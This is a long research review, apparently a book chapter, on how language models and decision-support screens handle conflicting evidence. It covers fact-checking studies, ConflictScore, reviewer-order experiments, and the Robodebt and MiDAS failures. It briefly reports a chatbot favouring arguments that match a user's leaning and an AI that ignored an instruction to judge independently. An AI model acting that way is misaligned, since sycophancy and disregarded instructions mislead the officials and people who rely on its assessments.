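Models do better when they receive all the evidence, but they still pick a side too often. Xu gave four newer models 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, along with the evidence its annotators had collected. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the models answered "supports" or "refutes" for 59% to 64% of the claims. A detailed prompt that argued for the "conflicting" verdict lowered this to between 21% and 48%.

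At least two of the models could identify many of the conflicts they had not reported. In a new conversation, Xu asked the models whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side despite the detailed prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of its 45. On claims where they had been right to pick a side, they reported a conflict 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models often failed to identify conflicts they had previously reported, so Xu drew no conclusion about those models.

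A model that finds a conflict when asked may not have noticed it while it was deciding. The labels are also uncertain. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged three to be genuine conflicts and the other judged two, with no claim in common. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be fair readings of the evidence.

#### Checking the verdict against the model's own labels

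A program can check the model's verdict against the label the model gave each passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) do this with a small Qwen model. If the model marks some passages as supporting a claim and others as refuting it, the program accepts only the verdict "conflicting". It replaces any other verdict with "not enough information", so the conflict is reported as missing evidence.

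This and three other rules together lowered accuracy on 100 AVeriTeC claims by six percentage points, to 65%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. Only six of the claims were conflicting, so the result doesn't show whether the conflict rule itself helps. A better version would use the labels the model has already supplied to change the verdict to "conflicting" when there is substantial evidence on both sides.

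### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that show which statements in a report the sources dispute, which a single verdict for the whole report doesn't show. A language model splits the report into claims and, for each claim, labels every source document as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

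The first measure is the share of claims that are conflicted. For the second, the program calculates this ratio for each claim and averages the results:

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both ConflictScores. Some older measures pass a claim if any document supports it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, such a measure would give a response a perfect mark even though four of its six claims are conflicted. The response's ConflictScores are 0.67 and 0.38.

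The labelling worked well in a test on 2,293 claims. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were genuine according to the datasets' labels.

Suppose the benefits program writes a report with three claims, and the file contains the usual four documents:

| Claim in the report | Tax record | Bank statement | Payslip | Employer's letter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
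| An employer paid this person wages in the tax year | Supports | Irrelevant | Supports | Supports | 0 |
| The account received unexplained deposits | Irrelevant | Supports | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0 |
| The claimant hid income | Supports | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | 0.50 |

One claim in three is conflicted, so the first score is 0.33. The average ratio is 0.50/3, or 0.17.

Suppose a credit agency and a data broker have each copied the tax record, and the program adds both copies to the file. The third claim then has four supporting documents and two contradicting ones. Its ratio falls to 0.33 and the average to 0.11, so the accusation looks less disputed even though the copies add no new evidence. With 18 copies, the claim's ratio would be 0.09.

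Copies of a document don't affect the share of conflicted claims, because a claim counts as conflicted once it has one document on each side. But this also means that a single worthless document can make a well-supported claim count as conflicted. Using weights of evidence avoids this problem, and copies still have no effect, provided that the program recognises them as copies. The file has 19 decibans for guilt and 17 against, so the contrary share is 17/36, or 0.47.

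Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat all documents equally. When they had a model assess each document's trustworthiness first, accuracy in one test rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Assessing trustworthiness also wouldn't solve the problem of copying, because a copy of a reliable record is reliable too.

The scores also don't detect omissions. A report with only the first two claims would score a perfect zero without mentioning the payslip's date or the employer's letter. A claim that every document contradicts also has a ratio of 1, which raises the average even though the sources agree with one another. An agency could use ConflictScore to find statements that are too confident, but it would need another check for missing counter-evidence.

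### Grading disagreements between peer reviewers

Some conflicts are more serious than others. *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) presents IMPACT, a system that grades contradictions between two peer reviews of the same scientific paper on a scale from 1 to 3. It is meant to help editors, who may have to compare several long reviews.

One language-model agent goes through the reviews aspect by aspect (originality, clarity, soundness and so on) and pairs up passages that seem to disagree. Two other agents grade each pair independently and can give it 0 if there is no real contradiction. If their grades differ, they argue for a fixed number of rounds, but neither may change its grade, which stops one from giving in to the other. A final agent reads the argument and picks one of the two grades.

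Kumar and colleagues tested IMPACT on 800 pairs of reviews, 352 of which contained at least one contradiction according to expert annotators. The best version missed 19% of the pairs with contradictions and raised false alarms on 16% of the others. GPT-5.2 alone missed 29% and raised false alarms on 30%. The argument between agents mainly prevented false alarms, which were at 26% without it. Agreement with the experts' grades was modest, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IMPACT often wrongly labeled vague evaluations as contradictions, or confused two aspects mentioned in the same sentence.

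Locking the grades is a useful idea for other judges, because models readily give way to a contrary opinion. But the final agent's choice hides the graders' disagreement, so the record should keep both arguments. The grade also measures how sharply two texts contradict each other, not the weight of the evidence. A neighbour's flat denial that the claimant ever worked may contradict the tax record more sharply than the payslip does, but the payslip is much stronger evidence.

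### Instructions, second passes and required fields

#### Instructions

Telling a model in general terms to be balanced achieves little. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered the share of conflicted claims by only one or two percentage points, to between 50% and 52%. A longer list of rules did no better overall, and one model's share rose to 56%. The way claims were scored may partly explain these results. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the scoring program may split this into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the report as a whole is balanced.

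Xu's detailed prompt had a much larger effect. It defined the "conflicting" verdict, listed four situations that call for it, gave three examples, and told the model not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes". GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well without the list and examples, but the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, picked a side more often. An agency should therefore at least define what counts as a conflict and tell the program not to resolve one silently.

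Xu states in one passage that the detailed prompt produces fewer false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence than the neutral prompt, but implies in another that it produces more. The published figures fit the second account, with an increase of 2 to 15 percentage points.

#### A second pass

Liu and colleagues also tried feeding conflicts back to the model. The model first answered each multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using ten documents from a Google search. ConflictScore then identified the conflicted claims, and the model answered again with that information.

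Accuracy rose for all four models, by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. A prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points, so part of the gain didn't need the second pass. On questions where ConflictScore had found a conflict, the second pass corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 1.6% to 3.9% of the right ones wrong.

One of the spoiled answers shows the danger of counting documents. A model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. On the second pass, it changed its answer to "yes" because several official-looking documents said so. The experiment measured whether the models chose the right answer, not whether they told the reader about the conflict. To get conflicts reported, an agency would have to require the model to name the disputed claims and the documents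 on each side in its second draft.

#### A required field

A third option is an output field for the strongest item against the verdict. The closest test is another of Xu's experiments, in which the model first listed the evidence on each side and then gave its verdict with the list in front of it. The table shows how often the models picked a side on conflicting claims:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt after listing evidence |
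|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four models. Mistral's rise could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labeled 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting", which raised that error rate from 9% to 20%. Much of its improvement therefore came from using the label more freely.

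The models also picked sides after listing evidence against them. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of these it had just listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same on 23 of 33. The best argument for requiring the field is that readers can see the contrary evidence even when the verdict doesn't reflect it, as long as the program passes the field on.

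The three remedies work well together. The instruction defines a conflict, the second pass checks the draft for overconfident claims, and the field ensures that the best contrary item reaches the report. An agency that can adopt only one should choose the field, because ordinary code can check that it is filled in. If the findings already have weights, code can also fill it in. For the claimant with four findings, the payslip has the most negative weight, −10 decibans, so code would enter the payslip regardless of what the model's draft mentions. The field should also accept "searched and found nothing" and "not searched", because a model that has to enter an objection may invent one.

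A majority vote among models can also hide one model's dissent. Xu examined 27 conflicting claims on which an older panel of three models had picked a side by majority vote. On 13 of them, one model had not picked a side and the other two outvoted it. Reporting "conflicting" whenever any model chose it cut the rate of side-picking from 19% to 10%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. It would be better to keep the majority verdict and report the dissent next to it.

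### False balance

A program that must always mention the other side could make settled questions look open. This is called false balance, and it also occurs when news reports give a fringe view the same space as the scientific consensus. GPT-5.6 Terra's extra "conflicting" verdicts show that this is a real risk. In the benefits office, false balance could let a guilty claimant escape because of a trivial objection, or lead officials to skip the contrary evidence because every report includes some.

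The remedy is to report how strong the contrary evidence is. Suppose another claimant has the tax match and the deposits, proper searches found no payslip or letter, and a neighbour vaguely remarks that the claimant wasn't working. The remark is worth −1 deciban, which lowers the probability of guilt from about 97% to 96%. The report should give it one line with those figures. Giving each side a paragraph, or returning the verdict "conflicting", would mislead the official. The program should use that verdict only for files with substantial evidence on both sides, such as the 10 decibans each way suggested earlier for referrals.

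The model should also report its probability estimate alongside the conflict. If the label "conflicting" replaced the probability, a 99% case with one serious piece of contrary evidence would look the same as a 15% case.

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the report gives dates and definitions. One dataset in Liu and colleagues' test has documents that give different population figures for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they describe different years. Xu's second dataset pairs Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, and in some of those pairs the later version is probably just an update. In these cases, the program should say which figure applies to which date instead of reporting that the sources disagree. The tax record and the payslip don't contradict each other either, because they concern the same wages. The report should give the dates of those wages and say that the deposits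 are still unexplained.

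## Showing the conflict to the reviewer

An official can still overlook a payslip that the program found, weighed correctly and put in its report. How likely that is depends partly on the screen. Here are four ways to present the claimant's file:

| Design | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| A verdict with a score | "Possible hidden income: 15%" |
| A verdict with reasons | The same, plus "tax match; unexplained deposits" |
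| A verdict with the strongest contrary item | The same, plus "payslip places the income outside the claim period" |
| Evidence on both sides, no verdict | All four findings, sorted by whether they support hidden income or count against it |

### Verdicts with scores and reasons

A verdict shown without its evidence can lead reviewers to make mistakes they would not have made on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

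Other tasks show a milder effect. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people on average gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.51 in their final estimates, about the same as their own. Time pressure appeared to increase the weight they gave the AI's estimate.

Adding reasons to a verdict often makes it more convincing without making people's decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some kinds of explanation made people follow the AI more often than a bare prediction did, again with no detectable change in accuracy.

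Inexperienced users may be most at risk of accepting a wrong AI suggestion. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a person's first choice was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the AI's suggestion came with a written explanation, people who had never used AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people who had.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports better results for explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% but didn't measurably help people tell good advice from bad. In the same experiment, participants who saw the AI's advice split by source overruled wrong advice less often. Designers of a benefits screen should therefore be careful about showing separate verdicts for the tax data, the bank data and so on, because several verdicts may be harder to resist than one.

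### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed dropping the recommendation. Under this approach, called evaluative AI, the program can rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each one. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of the program's conclusion.

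Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using Good's weight of evidence. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without a prediction. The Brier score in this table is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

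| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best Brier score and took no longer. But the program was wrong for half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Agreement with wrong predictions was 21 percentage points lower in the last column than in the first, and agreement with right predictions was 7 points lower. Even if everyone who abandoned a wrong prediction chose the right price, the last column's design would produce more right answers only if the program was right less than about 76% of the time.

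A balanced display also can't correct misleading evidence. One house had a high price, but all the evidence about "medium" was in its favor, and everybody chose "medium". If a benefits program never found the payslip, a balanced display of the remaining evidence would mislead the official in the same way.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany each estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education.

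| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on both sides, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The extra time was statistically significant, but the differences in Brier score were not. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. When people had to press buttons to see the evidence, only 63% opened both sides in every round. An official with a queue of files might check both sides even less often, so the payslip should be visible without a click.

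### How a recommendation changes the evidence people require

A screen can change people's decisions without changing how many they get right. Researchers detect this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the decision criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell guilty claimants from honest ones, and the decision criterion is how much evidence the person requires before saying "guilty".

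Let H be the share of guilty claimants whom an official finds guilty, and F the share of honest claimants whom the official wrongly finds guilty. Then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. An official with a criterion of zero is equally prone to both kinds of mistake, while one with a negative criterion accuses more readily.

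Suppose an official starts with a criterion of zero, and then a new screen lowers it by 0.19:

| | Guilty claimants found guilty | Honest claimants found guilty | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| New screen | 88% | 21% | 2 | −0.19 |

In a test where half the claimants are guilty, the official is right about 84% of the time with either screen. But if only 100 of 1,000 claimants are guilty, the official using the new screen catches four more guilty people and accuses another 45 honest ones.

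The shift of 0.19 comes from Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a given theme was present. There were ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without. The AI's help consisted of answers prepared with GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. A control group had no help, and the other four groups differed only in how the AI presented it:

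| Design | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor overall sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. But all three designs with a recommendation led people to require less evidence before saying that the theme was present. Letting people explore other interpretations did not undo this. For the first two designs in the table, the amount of evidence they required also fell between practice and test.

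People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

The result for the design without a recommendation is also less certain than it looks. Its standard error was 0.06, so the true change could be anything from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the −0.19 for a plain recommendation. The data distinguish this design much more clearly from a recommendation with an explanation.

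A lower criterion isn't always harmful. People in this experiment were cautious to begin with, so they missed fewer themes when it was lowered. In a benefits office, lowering it would lead to more false accusations, and an agency that measured only accuracy might not notice the increase.

People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with a plain one. If benefits reviews slowed in proportion, a half-hour review would take 50 minutes, and a million claimants would require about 12 officials instead of the seven estimated earlier. The increase could be much smaller if most of the half-hour is spent on phone calls.

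### Recommendations in medical emergencies

When time is very short, a recommendation may be worth having. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers. For each of 12 simulated cases, they decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. A voice described the case for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish deciding.

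Three cases had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the patient's information as the voice reported it and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations once the voice had finished. The experimenters designed a quarter of the recommendations to be wrong.

After excluding one participant who had technical trouble, they had 816 decisions to analyse:

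| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first difference was significant. The combination therefore did better than no support, but the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement.

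There are reasons to doubt that the recommendation improved accuracy. In 134 of the 408 decisions that should have come with a recommendation, the participant moved on before it appeared. The two displays were identical up to that point, but among final answers chosen before then, 64% were right in the recommendation cases and 55% were right with information alone. Participants corrected too few answers afterwards to explain the whole gap. Accuracy also didn't depend detectably on whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

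Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people stop and reconsider. One emergency doctor said something similar and added that this was useful even when the AI was wrong. If so, a prompt to reconsider might have the same effect without a recommendation. The experiment also didn't test a display of the evidence on each side. The designers had sketched one that separated the reasons for and against an intervention, but several doctors preferred a version that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time.

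An official deciding whether to stop someone's payments doesn't have to finish in 30 seconds, so the case for a quick recommendation is weaker there.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer can also judge the evidence before seeing the program's verdict. In many public systems, the program gives its assessment first and the official then confirms or changes it, as *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes. The paper cites a report that officials using RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

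Agudo and colleagues simulated such a system. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements that all pointed the same way. The AI's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half of the participants saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and half saw it after. In this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments harmed participants' judgments more when they saw the assessment first.

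Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order with 240 trainee teachers. They read about classroom situations and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. These are the shares of answers in which both choices matched those of an expert panel:

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
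| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected people from misleading advice, and apparently made them do only slightly worse when the advice was good. With bad advice, people who judged first did about as well as a group with no AI. Taking the figures at face value, judging first is better unless the advice is good more than about 94% of the time. But the loss under good advice is uncertain. The data are also consistent with a loss of roughly 12 points, which would lower the break-even point to about 57%.

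*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. In this trial, 70 doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The doctors in the second group had averaged 75% before they consulted the AI, while the AI alone scored about 90%. If an AI is that much better than the person it advises, showing its opinion first does little harm.

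Cases with conflicting evidence are different because one bad document can overturn the program's estimate. Having the reviewer judge first seems safer in those cases, although none of these experiments tested it on benefits officials.

The program should not have access to the official's first judgment. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. If an official told such a program "I think she's guilty", it might not mention the payslip.

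### Devil's advocates and weak objections

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing opinion. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), this can improve decisions, but people tend to argue weakly for objections they don't believe, and constantly opposing colleagues is awkward. A language model avoids the awkwardness. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave a model this role in group decisions that already had AI advice. In risk-prediction tasks, such a model led people to examine the information more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions.

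An AI can also challenge one person's reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people choose investments with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other commented on the user's own written reasoning. The comments led to slightly better results, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas for less effort. Participants split evenly over which they preferred.

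Reicherts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues that comes close to testing a "strongest contrary item". One version of an AI listed the evidence for and against every answer, and another highlighted only the evidence against the answer the user preferred. Both versions had advantages and disadvantages compared with a plain recommendation.

Showing a contrary item can backfire if it is weak. In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) report four experiments on how people's confidence changes when they hear both sides of a dispute. A case that people had independently judged to weakly support one side often made listeners more confident in the other side. This was more likely when the first case they heard was strong. McKenzie and colleagues explain that people expect each side to present a biased summary, so a case has to be fairly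 strong to persuade them. When the weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved confidence toward the side it supported.

Listeners have some reason to treat a weak defence as a sign of guilt. If an advocate has searched hard for a defence and offers only a neighbour's vague remark, there may be nothing better to find. If proper searches for a claimant's payslip and letter found neither, the failed searches outweigh the remark, and together they support guilt. But the program has already counted the failed searches. An official who sees only "15 reasons to suspect, one remark against" may count them again, or may assume that someone searched when nobody did.

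The screen should list failed searches separately, with a note that the program reports everything it found on both sides. The note's wording follows from McKenzie and colleagues' result, but they didn't test it on a screen.

Mixed evidence could occasionally harden the view an official already holds, which may worry some designers. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* revisited a famous 1979 study of this effect and found it to be real but infrequent.

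### A screen for the benefits case

A screen for the claimant with four findings could take the official through these steps:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | "Did this claimant hide income during the claim period? About 1 in 10 claimants do. We referred this case because there is strong evidence on both sides." |
| 2. Evidence | The comparison below, with a link to each original document |
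| 3. Items not counted | "Credit agency's wage record: a copy of the tax record, so we counted the wages once." |
| 4. First judgment | The official enters a probability and the most important reason. The program cannot read either. |
| 5. Program's estimate | "15%. Without the payslip: 64%. Without the tax record: 1%. Check first: ask the employer to confirm the payslip." |
| 6. Decision | The official decides, or asks for more evidence, and explains any strong item that points the other way. |

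The comparison in step 2 groups the findings by the point they concern. The percentages show how often each finding turns up among claimants who hid income and among honest claimants.

| Point | Supports hidden income | Counts against hidden income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Tax record: an employer reported wages in the same tax year (60% of those who hid income, 3% of honest claimants) | Payslip: the income fell outside the claim period (5% and 50%). Photograph, not yet confirmed. |
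| End of the job | Searched tax and bank records: nothing found | Employer's letter: the job ended before the claim began (10% and 50%). Not yet confirmed. |
| Deposits | Bank statements: unexplained deposits (80% and 20%) | Nobody has asked the claimant. |

This layout shows at a glance that the payslip counters the tax record but not the deposits. Separate lists of evidence for and against would hide that. Grouping the evidence by point is a plausible improvement, but it still needs testing.

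#### Order

The screen shows the evidence first, and the estimate only after the official has made their own judgment. This order is the best-tested part of the screen's design, with support from Agudo and colleagues and from Yan, though the trial by Everett and colleagues is a real exception. Order also affects how people respond to arbitrary figures. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw such a figure before the relevant information moved on average only 51% of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68% for people who saw the figure afterwards.

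Every referred case should go through the same steps, and this should be stated on the screen. Otherwise, officials may infer something from the missing estimate, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

#### Equal prominence

Both columns have the same width and type size, and neither is hidden behind a button. Le and colleagues found a benefit from showing both sides and Kornowicz did not, but Kornowicz's click data support keeping the evidence in view. Each finding has its frequencies next to it so that equal prominence doesn't imply equal weight and create false balance. Officials might misread those percentages, so an agency should check whether they do before using them.

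#### Originals and summaries

The screen shows the decisive fact and links to the document, because a one-line summary is quicker to read but can leave out the date that matters. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the underlying documents more, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. Sceptical people may already be more inclined to open documents, so this doesn't show that access to them makes people more independent.

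We include the words "not yet confirmed" because a tidy summary can make a photographed payslip look as certain as an official record. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer that uses blue for evidence the user has confirmed and grey for unverified evidence. The user can also move an item to the other side or remove it. A benefits agency should keep a record of any such change.

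#### Discounted items

If the program ignores an item or reduces its weight, the official should see the item and the reason. For the photographed payslip, the screen could say "weight reduced: photograph not confirmed", and the official could phone the employer to confirm the payslip and then restore its full weight. If the program dropped the payslip without showing this, the official wouldn't know to phone. The argument for this feature is strong, but none of the experiments here tested it on its own.

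#### Written reasons

Many systems prompt for a reason only when the official disagrees with the program, which makes agreeing less work. Agreeing may also feel safer, since some of the doctors Mastrianni and colleagues spoke to worried about the legal consequences of departing from a recorded recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

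The screen instead requires officials to explain the evidence against their decision. An official who finds the claimant guilty has to explain why the payslip doesn't settle the matter, and one who clears the claimant has to explain the tax record. Somebody handling an appeal can check a reason like "Payslip rejected: the employer says it did not issue it", but not one like "Payslip considered". This rule is plausible but unproven, and officials who are short of time could resort to stock phrases.

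#### Testing the whole screen

The parts of the screen may work less well together than separately, so the agency should test the complete screen on old files whose correct answers it knows. Some officials would use the screen as designed, and others would see the program's estimate at the start. The agency should then calculate sensitivity and the criterion for each version, because accuracy alone could hide a rise in false accusations.

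For an official like the one in the earlier example, detecting a shift of 0.19 would take about 500 judgments of guilty claimants and 500 of honest ones for each version. The agency would need more if its officials differ a lot. It should also include files with a missing or forged payslip, since a screen that works only when the evidence is sound would fail in the cases that most need a reviewer.

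## How suppressed counter-evidence shows in systems in use

The invented benefits case resembles a debt-recovery program, later known as Robodebt, that the Australian government ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The program compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. It demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom could have cleared themselves with old payslips.

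### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. Robodebt spread each figure evenly over its period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. Suppose a person earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and lived on benefits from January to June. If the tax record shows that sum for the full year, averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The person truthfully declared no earnings for the 13 fortnights on benefits, so the program counts A$13,000 as undeclared income.

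The averaging rule ignored when people earned their money. Both honest and dishonest people with irregular work could have a gap between their averaged and declared income. If the gap appeared for 95% of dishonest recipients with irregular work and 90% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio would be 1.06, or about 0.2 decibans. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Robodebt Royal Commission, said in the ANU Reporter article *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging in 2017.

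The department had used tax data before Robodebt, but it had also looked for counter-evidence. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that compliance officers used to review the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department dropped this step and told recipients to explain the gap themselves. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that they owed the money and were at fault, and added a 10% fee.

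Recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department had the power to obtain those documents itself. It counted a missing payslip against people without looking for one.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in compensation, in addition to an earlier settlement. None of the debts based only on averaging had a proper legal basis, though some recipients may have owed money that a fortnight-by-fortnight calculation would have shown.

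The department also lost counter-evidence about the method itself. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Kyrou counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, and the department neither challenged the adverse ones nor told later appellants about them. In 2018 somebody in the department advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

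Some of the rulings didn't reach the people responsible for acting on them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted never having read a 2017 decision against the scheme. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse decisions.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), the state's program for detecting unemployment fraud, made similar mistakes between 2013 and 2015. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly across its weeks, so somebody who had stopped working before claiming benefits could face a fraud accusation.

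According to a US federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS next sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud by default. Michigan then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Silence is weak evidence of fraud if many honest people never see the question, but MiDAS treated it as decisive. If 60% of dishonest claimants and 50% of honest ones failed to reply, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is less than one deciban.

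Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them on its own, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that an agency can't assume a finding is sound because an employee handled the file. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

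### Horizon

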